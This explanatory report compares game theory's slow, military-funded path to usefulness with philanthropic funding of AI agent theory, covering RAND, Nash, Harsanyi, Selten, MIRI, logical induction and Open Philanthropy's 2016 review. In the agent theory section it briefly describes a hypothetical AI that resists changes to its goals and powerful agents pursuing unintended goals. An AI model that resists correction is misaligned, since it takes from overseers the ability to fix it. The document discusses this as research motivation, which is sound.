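# What Game Theory's Delayed Success Means for Philanthropic Funding of AI Agent Theory

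## What are game theory and AI agent theory?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and economists, biologists and auction designers now use it routinely. AI agent theory is a younger and much smaller field. Its practitioners, who often call it agent foundations, use mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. They hope the answers will help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

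### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which at least one party can do well only by anticipating what the others will do. The parties, called players, can be people, firms, animals or countries. A player's strategy is a complete plan for responding to anything the others might do. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry uses a river crossing to show how a game differs from an ordinary decision. A traveller choosing between a safe bridge and one exposed to falling rocks needs only to compare the risks, because the danger from the rocks doesn't depend on what he plans to do. If an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the safe bridge may be the worst choice, since she will expect him there. She also knows that he knows this, so each can keep revising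 their choice in light of the other's reasoning, with no obvious place to stop.

Almost every such problem involves chance, so the payoffs have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure this. For example, a woman might prefer outcome A to B and B to C. If A has the value 1 and C the value 0, and she is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B is worth 0.7 to her. Anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so such a person prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4. Standard game theory assumes that every player chooses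 this way.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax solution

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The river crossing is zero-sum if the fugitive's payoff is 1 for escaping and 0 for dying, and the pursuer's payoff is always the negative of the fugitive's. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are two bridges and the rocks kill half of those who cross beneath them. The table gives the fugitive's expected payoff, which is also his chance of escape.

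| | Pursuer waits at the safe bridge | Pursuer waits at the rocky bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Fugitive takes the safe bridge | 0 | 1 |
| Fugitive takes the rocky bridge | 1/2 | 0 |

If the fugitive settles on one bridge and the pursuer guesses which, he dies, so he does better to choose at random. Suppose he takes the safe bridge with probability *p*. If she waits there, he escapes only by taking the rocky bridge and surviving the rocks, which has probability (1 − *p*)/2. If she waits at the rocky bridge, he escapes with probability *p*. He doesn't know where she will wait, so he makes the smaller of these probabilities as large as he can, which he does by setting them equal. Then *p* = (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* = 1/3, and his chance of escape is one in three wherever she waits.

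The pursuer can make the same calculation. If she waits at the safe bridge with probability *q*, he escapes with probability 1 − *q* if he takes the safe bridge and *q*/2 if he takes the rocky one. These are equal when *q* = 2/3, and his chance is again one in three. So he can guarantee himself at least 1/3, she can guarantee that he gets no more, and neither can gain by changing strategy. He should take the dangerous bridge two times out of three, because she mostly guards the other.

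This is the minimax solution, so named because each player minimises the maximum harm the opponent can do. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, as long as the players may randomise. Each side therefore has a best strategy that does not require guessing the opponent's psychology. A duel between two aircraft has much the same structure as the river crossing. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016) recounts that mathematicians at RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, worked on such duels after the war.

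### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Few real conflicts are zero-sum. Two countries can both lose a war, and two firms can both profit from ending a price war. John Nash, then a doctoral student at Princeton, introduced the central idea for games in general in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The solution to the river crossing is an example, since neither the fugitive nor the pursuer can improve on their mixture while the other keeps to theirs.

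The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of RAND, and the story to the mathematician Albert Tucker. In the story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells, and a prosecutor invites each to confess and give evidence against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. Each entry in the table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

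| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She does better by defecting in either case, so she defects, and because the game is symmetric, the other player does too. Each gets 1, though both could have had 3 by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs.

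Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. When both players defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. When both cooperate, either player can rise from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one defects, the other can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting too. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it can be bad for everyone in it. Only observation can show whether real people end up there.

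### Why some researchers want a theory of agents

The players in these examples are defined by little more than their strategies and payoffs. To solve the game, a theorist needs to know what the prisoner wants and what he can do, but not what sort of thing he is or how he makes his decision. Agent theorists study what sort of thing an agent is and how it makes decisions.

They do so because many alignment researchers fear a powerful agent that pursues a goal people did not want it to have. Most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong depend on such an agent, according to *Some summaries of agent foundations work*, a collection posted on the forum LessWrong. Someone who could say precisely what an agent is might be able to recognise one, or build one with limits. Two practical questions in *My research agenda in agent foundations* are how to tell whether a machine-learning system is an agent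 or contains one, and whether a powerful optimising system could exist whose effects stay inside a fixed domain.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025), who works in the field, argues for developing this theory before such agents exist. He believes powerful agents are fatally dangerous by default, so nobody should build one to find out how it behaves. He also thinks experiments on today's models don't help him, because those models do not yet show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He cites computing as a precedent. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what a machine could and could not compute, before the general-purpose electronic computer existed, and physicists and computer scientists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

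An anonymous commenter under the post objected that researchers can already test their ideas on two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and that if a theory applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it when a stronger system arrives. This is a reasonable objection, and the Turing precedent only partly answers it. Turing could check his definition of computation against what human clerks did with pencil and paper, whereas Altair concedes that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

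### The main questions

Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI (2016) described a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project as its largest to date. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), by two MIRI researchers, sets out the field's central difficulty by contrasting Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the entire game in his head, acts on it only through the controller and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she can alter her own workings, perhaps for the worse.

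Existing theories of rational choice mostly describe agents that, like Alexei, are separate from their environment. A well-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, and nobody has an equally clear account of how such a system should reason.

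Decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, gets harder for an agent like Emmy. An agent that knows itself well enough may know in advance what it will do. The probability of any other action is then zero, so calculating that action's expected utility with the usual rule of conditional probability means dividing zero by zero. An AI system that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact duplicate of itself faces a different problem. The two will presumably make the same move, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each, which seems to be a reason to cooperate. But every step of the argument for defecting still holds, and philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right. Game theorists now take such cases seriously too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda, for example, includes games between players who can read some of one another's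 source code.

Another question is how to make an agent that accepts correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because a changed version of itself would do the wrong thing by the standard of its current goal. Researchers want to describe an agent that would let its makers change it, or even help them do so.

### Logical induction

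The field's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π can be calculated without observing anything, unlike the result of a coin flip, but a person who has not done the calculation can reasonably be unsure whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic every statement implies a true one. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

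*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, so a belief of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell the share at 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited sum and running reasonably fast on a computer.

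The digits of π illustrate this condition. Suppose the market kept pricing the statement "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit after another. A trader who sold a share each time would collect 30 cents and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of some 20 cents a share. A logical inductor cannot allow this to continue forever, so its prices must settle near 10 cents, the right price for someone with no quick way to calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the condition. They also proved that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and that it learns many patterns among mathematical statements well before those statements are proved.

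A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the ordinary laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues see this argument as closely analogous to von Neumann and Morgenstern's case for expected utility. Their own condition is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books, because it rules out only the exploitation a fast computer could find.

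*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the work on logical uncertainty. Its inventors, however, described logical induction as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, because it wastes computing resources, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It gives an answer to what good reasoning about unproved mathematics could mean, but engineers could not install it in an AI system.

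### The comparison

Agent theory may be in a somewhat similar position to game theory in the late 1940s. It has some elegant results, philanthropic funders who hope it will lead to safe AI, and no large practical use. Game theory then had a deep theorem about a narrow class of games, funding from a US military that hoped for a science of warfare, and few uses that justified the hope. The military was largely disappointed, but within a few decades, after other people had changed the theory a good deal, game theory was a standard tool of economics and biology.

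A funder could take three lessons from this. The first is to be patient, because a theory can take decades to become useful. The second is to be slow to judge a young theory by its predictions, because people in some of the first game theory experiments did not play as predicted, and the theory succeeded anyway. The third is that a sponsor's assumptions about what the problem is can get built into the mathematics and stay there. A single success story cannot establish any of these lessons, so each has to be tested against the history of game theory and what agent theorists have done so far.

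## Did game theory fail its patron, and who made it succeed?

The US Air Force paid mathematicians to turn war into a science and got little for its money, although it did get some useful research. Game theory became a standard tool after academics repaired it. John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did most to repair it and shared a Nobel prize for that work in 1994, all worked at some point for the military or for an arms-control agency. The usual short history is mostly wrong to credit academics with no ties to the military. Private foundations also paid for parts of the work from the late 1940s on.

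### What the Air Force wanted

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War, wanted to keep the civilian scientists who had improved its bombing campaigns. One group had proposed removing the B-29 bomber's armour, against the service's doctrine, and more of the lighter, faster planes came home. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* recounts that Arnold and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds to start Project RAND. It began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit organisation in May 1948.

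*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes the goal of RAND's researchers as a complete "science of warfare" that would let the Air Force optimise its overall performance. John Williams, who ran the mathematics department, argued in 1947 that scientists' earlier success with small, isolated parts of warfare justified an attempt on the whole subject.

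A science of warfare needs a common scale to compare, for example, losing ten bombers to destroy a factory with losing two to damage a railway. RAND called its scale "military worth", a single index of what an operation gains and loses. The idea came from the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime research group under the mathematician Warren Weaver, and three of its former staff brought it to RAND. Weintraub notes that Weaver compared military worth to utility and referred his readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

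Game theory therefore looked like a good fit. It already had a scale for valuing outcomes, and it could handle an opponent who thinks. The Cold War also seemed to match the theory's best-understood case, the zero-sum game, because two hostile powers might fight a single, decisive nuclear war.

At a meeting in December 1946, the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks urged RAND to stay close to hard data about weapons and their physical effects, arguing that every step away from the data would make the results less reliable. But Olaf Helmer, one of the three men from Weaver's panel, wanted general methods for making decisions under uncertainty. The group settled on a plan closer to Helmer's.

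The Air Force spent fairly little on game theory. In the first half of 1949, the mathematics department received 12% of RAND's research budget, compared with 29% for missiles, and game theory was only part of its work. Von Neumann's contract covered the thoughts he had while shaving and paid him $200 a month, then an average salary.

### Duels and pursuit games

The mathematicians were good at the problems that suited the theory. In a typical duel, two pilots fly towards each other, each has one shot, and each is more likely to hit the closer he gets. Suppose both are equally accurate and each would notice the other's shot. A pilot who fires when his chance of hitting is *p* wins with probability *p*, because if he misses, the other pilot can wait until he is too close to miss. A pilot who lets his opponent fire first at the same distance wins if the opponent misses, which has probability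 1 − *p*. Firing first is better once *p* exceeds 1 − *p*, so both should fire when the chance of a hit reaches one half.

The answer changes if the guns are silent, because neither pilot can tell whether the other has already fired and missed. If a pilot always fires at the same distance, his opponent can fire just before he does, so he should choose the distance at random. For two equally accurate pilots, the best strategy is to choose only among distances where the chance of a hit is at least one third.

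RAND's researchers worked on many variations, including duels with three sides and pursuit games in which fighters chase bombers or submarines hunt other submarines. Military researchers also took up the Colonel Blotto problem, an older puzzle in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Other patrons had similar questions. Robert Aumann, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on game theory, first studied the subject in the mid-1950s because Bell Labs was developing a defensive missile. In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005), he said the problem was to defend a city against a squadron of aircraft in which most were decoys and a few carried nuclear weapons.

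### Why it disappointed

All these problems have two sides with opposite aims, fixed rules and a clear end, which few wars have. A nuclear war would not be zero-sum, allies have interests of their own, the number of countries involved can change, and governments that survive one crisis learn from it before the next. Hounshell writes that RAND's researchers could not put these features into a workable mathematical form.

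Helmer noticed a more basic difficulty in the late 1940s. Game theory assumes that each player has a utility function, or scale of payoffs, but it is unclear what that would mean for a country, which is not a person. Helmer asked the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was spending the summer at RAND, to write an explanation. Arrow wrote a 1949 RAND memorandum that became his doctoral dissertation and a famous book. He showed that no general method of combining individual preferences into a collective ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Economists still teach the result, but it was a spillover, a benefit outside the patron's purpose, and did not help with planning air campaigns.

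In 1950 Nash extended the theory well beyond zero-sum games, but his work did not satisfy the planners either. He proposed treating bargaining as a series of moves in a larger game in which nobody could make a binding promise. According to Weintraub, questions of power and trust kept coming up in the military's multiplayer war games, and reducing bargaining in this way made the games less interesting to planners who wanted to know how real people made decisions.

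Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, gave the best-known verdict: "For our purposes, Game Theory has been quite disappointing." He was not a neutral judge, since his department was replacing the game theorists as one of the most important parts of RAND, and he was speaking only of RAND's purposes. But several leading game theorists left RAND, and by the 1960s researchers there had largely moved on to other methods.

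RAND's wider project, a general theory of air warfare, failed too. RAND's first big attempt to optimise a bombing campaign against the Soviet Union covered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Edwin Paxson led the study, which aimed to maximise damage per dollar in a single strike. It recommended a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned bombers but ignored how little material the United States had for atomic bombs. RAND gave up on the general theory after a second large study, on air defence, also fell short. Game theory was one of several tools that could not deliver what RAND had hoped for, so the failure should not be blamed on it alone.

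The Air Force did get useful work from RAND, and the most useful mathematical product was probably linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources. Researchers also did better with narrower questions. In 1954, a study led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases before they took off. The Air Force's leaders eventually accepted his advice to keep the bombers dispersed within the United States, over LeMay's objections.

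Game theory itself contributed mainly a way of thinking about deterrence. Aumann's example is the craze for nuclear fallout shelters around 1960. A shelter looks defensive, but it also reduces the harm a war would do to the country that builds it, so an opponent may reasonably conclude that the builder is preparing to strike first and expects retaliation. Aumann also believes that game-theoretic thinking influenced President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis. That is an advocate's recollection, and it's hard to know whether Kennedy would have acted differently without game theory.

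### How Nash, Harsanyi and Selten repaired the theory

Nash arrived at Princeton as a graduate student in September 1948 and had his main result ready for publication fourteen months later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had treated games that had more than two players, or were not zero-sum, as contests between coalitions whose members could make binding agreements. Their solution did not always exist. Nash dropped the binding agreements and proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may randomise. A theorist could now model almost any conflict and know that it had an equilibrium.

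Nash did not get this idea from von Neumann. The mathematician Harold Kuhn, a fellow student of Nash's, introduced the seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He said that von Neumann and Morgenstern had publicly criticised Nash's approach several times. In his view, the young Princeton mathematicians of those years were mostly repairing faults in the 1944 book.

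Others took a long time to make full use of this repair. Harsanyi said at the same seminar that Nash's papers first led theorists to study games with and without binding agreements separately, and that they put more effort into games with binding agreements. Their attention shifted to games without them only in about 1970–80. Kuhn thought economists were slow to take up game theory partly because it was too mathematical for most of them, and partly because the military paid for most of the early research, so the main applications were military problems.

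Harsanyi solved a different problem, which arises when players don't know all of each other's options and payoffs. Suppose a firm is considering entering a market but doesn't know whether the incumbent has high or low costs. The entrant has to guess the incumbent's costs, the incumbent has to guess what the entrant believes about them, and so on without end. Game theorists had regarded this difficulty as insurmountable, according to the 1994 Nobel Prize *Award ceremony speech*.

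In three articles in 1967–68, Harsanyi proposed that each player could be one of several types. Chance picks the types, everyone knows the probabilities, and each player learns only their own type. A strategy is a plan for what a player would do as each type. In the example, the established firm has two types. Suppose the entrant would gain 2 against a high-cost firm, which would make room for it, and lose 3 against a low-cost firm, which would undercut it. If the probability of low costs is *p*, the entrant expects to gain 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 2 − 5*p*. It should enter if *p* is less than 2/5.

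The established firm can work this out too. If its costs are high, it may cut its prices to look like a low-cost firm, and a sensible entrant will allow for that when it sees low prices. All of this is now part of an ordinary game, so Nash's equilibrium applies. The method's weakness is that it assumes everyone starts with the same probabilities. This may be reasonable for firms in a familiar industry, but much less so for two governments that distrust each other.

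Selten worked on equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose both firms' costs are known. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the established firm gets 3. If it enters, the established firm can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives each −1. In one Nash equilibrium, the established firm plans to start a price war if the entrant comes in, so the entrant stays out. Neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, because the entrant would drop from 0 to −1 and the established firm never has to carry out its threat. But if the entrant did come in, the established firm would rather have 1 than −1, so the entrant has no reason to believe the threat.

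In 1965 Selten solved this by requiring the players' strategies to be an equilibrium in every later part of the game, including parts they don't expect to reach. This rules out the price war. In 1975 he proposed a stricter test, in which each player has a tiny chance of choosing any move by mistake. If the entrant might come in by accident, planning a price war lowers the established firm's expected profit, so the firm gives up the plan. Both are refinements, which are changes to a theory that remove implausible answers or let it handle new cases.

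### Economics, biology and market design

Economists took up the repaired theory within about a decade. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* dates the change to the 1970s, when economists also began to study markets where one side knows more than the other. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars was an early example, and papers on hiring and insurance followed. Erickson (2015), in *The World the Game Theorists Made*, dates the theory's revival in economics to the 1980s. The dates may differ only because the first marks the early influential papers and the second marks when most economists knew the methods.

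The largest effect was in industrial economics, the study of how firms compete. Before Harsanyi, economists had no general way to analyse a price cut meant to mislead a rival, or a regulator who did not know a firm's costs. Arrow (2001), in *John C. Harsanyi*, notes that economists also applied Harsanyi's method to strikes and bank runs. He writes that Harsanyi was doing abstract theory and probably never imagined many of these uses.

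Biologists changed the theory more radically. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to explain why animals of the same species often fight with restraint. In their models, a strategy is an inherited behaviour rather than a reasoned choice, and its payoff is the number of offspring it tends to produce. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if natural selection will keep out any rare alternative once nearly every animal in the population follows it.

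The simplest model has two kinds of animal, hawks and doves. Hawks fight until they win or are hurt, and doves back down if the other animal fights. Two animals meet over food worth 2, and an injury counts as −4. Two hawks are equally likely to win or be hurt, so each gets −1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. If a fraction *h* of the animals are hawks, a hawk expects 2 − 3*h* and a dove expects 1 − *h*. The population settles at *h* = 1/2, where these are equal, because whichever kind is rarer does better, and so fights are limited even though no animal is trying to limit them.

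Maynard Smith did not know about Nash's work until Peter Hammerstein, a former student of Selten's, joined his research group at the University of Sussex and told him. Hammerstein and Selten then showed that an evolutionarily stable strategy is a special kind of Nash equilibrium. Nash had described something similar in his 1950 thesis, suggesting that an equilibrium could arise in a large population whose members learn from experience and don't need to understand the whole game. He never published that part, so biologists had to find the idea themselves.

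The most visible successes came in mechanism design, the practice of choosing a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a desired result. Auctions are a natural case, since bidders usually don't know what an item is worth to their rivals. Suppose two people submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each believes the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the other person always bids half their value, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/50. Someone who values the item at *v* can expect to gain (*v* − *b*) × *b*/50, which is largest when *b* = *v*/2, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their value. A seller can make similar calculations for other rules and compare the results before holding the auction.

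In July 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held its first auctions of radio spectrum, using rules that game theorists, including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, helped design. The FCC offered related licences at the same time and kept the bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any. This let bidders change their plans as prices rose, which matters to a company that needs several licences that work together. The first sale, of ten nationwide licences for services such as paging, raised about $617 million. Britain's sale of five licences for third-generation mobile phones in 2000, which game theorists also helped design, raised about £22.5 billion.

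These sums overstate what the theory contributed. The licences would have been valuable under almost any rules, and Britain sold them near the peak of a boom in telecommunications shares. Its auction raised about €650 per inhabitant, whereas Switzerland's raised about €20 later the same year. Some of that gap was due to market conditions, and some to Swiss rules that did little to attract new bidders. The auctions show that game theory had become a practical tool, but it's hard to estimate how much of the proceeds it accounted for.

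Matching markets assign people to places without using prices. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure that could, for example, assign new doctors to hospitals. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no more rejections. At the end, no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have. In the 1990s Alvin Roth led a redesign of the American system for placing new doctors, and hospitals first used the new version in 1998. But the medical profession had already found a closely related procedure by trial and error and had been using it since the early 1950s. Game theory explained why it worked and helped Roth adapt it to married couples who wanted jobs near each other.

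### Who paid

Military and foundation money is easiest to trace in the early steps. The table shows the recorded support for each main advance.

| Advance | Date | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's equilibrium | 1950–51 | Atomic Energy Commission, Office of Naval Research |
| Harsanyi's incomplete information | 1967–68 | US universities, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an earlier Rockefeller Foundation fellowship |
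| Selten's refinements | 1965 and 1975 | German universities, with arms-control work between the two |
| Games in biology | 1973 | British universities |
| Auction and matching design | 1990s onwards | Governments, companies that planned to bid, and medical organisations |

The Office of Naval Research was important from the start. Mina Rees, the mathematician who built up its mathematics programme, arranged support for Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton. The participants included Nash, Kuhn, Gale and Shapley, young mathematicians who later produced some of the most useful ideas in game theory, including the matching procedure. Nash thanked the Atomic Energy Commission for financial support in the 1950 paper that announced his equilibrium, and he also did some research under RAND's auspices. But he wrote his first important work, on bargaining, as an undergraduate essay for an economics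 course, before he knew that game theory existed.

Military and other government support continued in the 1960s, with a different aim. Aumann told Hart that Morgenstern and Kuhn founded a consulting firm in Princeton called Mathematica, which began working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964. Its first project studied inspections, in which one side looks for weapons the other may be hiding. A larger project on the Geneva disarmament talks began in 1965. The team included Aumann, Harsanyi, Selten and several other leading theorists.

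In the Geneva talks, the same negotiators met again and again, and neither side knew how many weapons the other had. Earlier theory had not combined these two features, so Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed a theory of repeated games with incomplete information. Their main finding was that, in the long run, a player can't use private information without revealing it. A government that always asks for terms that suit its true arsenal will eventually show the other side what that arsenal is. They wrote up the work in reports between 1966 and 1968, but only specialists could get copies until MIT Press published the reports as a book in 1995.

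Harsanyi gave a similar account. In his 1994 Nobel lecture, he said that the agency had employed about ten young game theorists as consultants, and that he had developed his simpler approach to incomplete information as a member of that group. The most important repair to game theory since Nash was therefore partly a product of the Cold War. But the contract can't fully explain it. Harsanyi had published an article on bargaining without knowing the opponent's utility function in 1962, two years before Mathematica began working for the agency, and Arrow doesn't mention the agency in his account of Harsanyi's career. Harsanyi seems to have already been working on the problem, and the arms talks gave him a pressing example and very good colleagues.

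The case for Selten is weaker. He published his first refinement in 1965, in a German article about competition between firms, so the Geneva project probably had little to do with it. But he had spent 1960–61 with Morgenstern's research group at Princeton, and he worked alongside Harsanyi on the Geneva project before publishing the second refinement. Aumann remembers the team's meetings as very intense and full of ideas about how to choose between equilibria.

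The short history therefore wrongly describes these men as outsiders. They were outside the Air Force, and their later patron wanted to limit weapons rather than win wars, but they belonged to a small group who had often met through government-funded research. The biologists come closest to being outside rescuers, but Weintraub writes that biologists often came across game theory through research on conflict resolution, which had grown out of arguments about the arms race.

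Game theory also had philanthropic support. When RAND left Douglas Aircraft in 1948, the Ford Foundation gave it a large interest-free loan and promised to back its commercial borrowing, which allowed RAND to continue its research and put up its own building in Santa Monica. Around 1950 Ford gave RAND another couple of million dollars for behavioural science. From 1953 the foundation made grants that brought game theorists into contact with researchers in other fields, especially at the Universities of Chicago and Michigan. It also paid for summer schools, conferences and a new Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford.

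These grants helped game theory spread beyond mathematics. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, both in contact with the behavioural scientists at Michigan, wrote *Games and Decisions* (1957), which explained the theory to readers who could not follow von Neumann and Morgenstern. Many social scientists learned the subject from it. The grants also had effects the military would not have chosen. Anatol Rapoport, one of the Michigan researchers, used game theory to argue against Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who thought a country could survive and even win a nuclear war.

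The Rockefeller Foundation's contribution was smaller but perhaps just as important. Weaver, one of its programme directors, advised RAND in its early years. In the 1950s the foundation also paid for Harsanyi, a Hungarian refugee teaching in Australia, to study at Stanford with Arrow. Arrow soon found that he could teach Harsanyi little about economic theory and asked why he was bothering with a doctorate. Harsanyi replied that he needed one for his career.

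Ford wanted to build up behavioural science, and Rockefeller was running a general fellowship scheme for Australians, so neither seems to have set out to fund game theory specifically. Harsanyi's fellowship lasted one year, and he published his theory of incomplete information about a decade later, when he was at Berkeley and consulting for a government agency. An evaluation of the fellowship's effect on game theory after only a few years would have missed his most influential work.

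## How have philanthropists funded and judged AI agent theory?

Philanthropists have funded agent theory mostly by supporting MIRI, whose main funder doubted that the theory was useful. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed MIRI's agent theory and concluded that the work had made limited progress and would probably do little to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, and much more over the next four years. MIRI's leaders then lost confidence that the theory would be ready in time, and MIRI parted with its agent theory team in 2024. Two recent funding calls are closer to game theory because they concern how AI systems behave towards each other and their users.

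### The 2016 review

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment in about 2003. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent theory its main work. By 2016 it was spending a little under $2 million a year.

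Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, because it didn't fit any one academic subfield and few people had the right background. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, and MIRI sent five from the previous eighteen months. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, to show what an extra researcher might contribute. This also excluded older work with Paul Christiano, who had since become one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

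The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four advisers read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the group met for a day to compare impressions.

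The paper that impressed the reviewers most, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with software that updates itself. For example, an operating system might have to protect a certain file from being overwritten while being free to rewrite its own code. Before it installs a new version, it should check a proof that the new version will protect the file too. The new version will check later versions in the same way, so the proof has to cover the new version's own proof-checking. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which seems to rule out trusting a successor that uses the same logic.

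Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version of a self-updating program a slightly stronger logic than the next, so that it could approve its successor. A program with ten levels of trust can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on until the levels run out. They implemented the method in HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an outside review of their paper. The reviewer guessed that only about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

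Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the problem would ever matter. One expected advanced AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb, use logic only where it helped, and so be unaffected by a puzzle about proofs. The other thought the work about as promising as most AI safety research, which they considered fairly speculative, but believed developers would probably have to test whether their systems reasoned well instead of proving it.

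Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, replied for the institute in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be built on logic. He and his colleagues used logic because it already had good tools for describing what computer programs do. He also argued that rules of thumb are approximations, and that they probably won't work well if the thing they approximate would not work.

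Soares thought most of the disagreement came from two other questions. One was how hard it would be to align a system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The other was whether basic research could change which kind of powerful AI people built first. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking the mathematics.

The other papers did less well. An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* liked the general area and called the paper's authors smart, but said they lacked "real computer science sensibilities". Soares conceded that neither this paper nor a companion paper on learning from delayed feedback was very compelling by itself, and said their value lay in the relationship between them.

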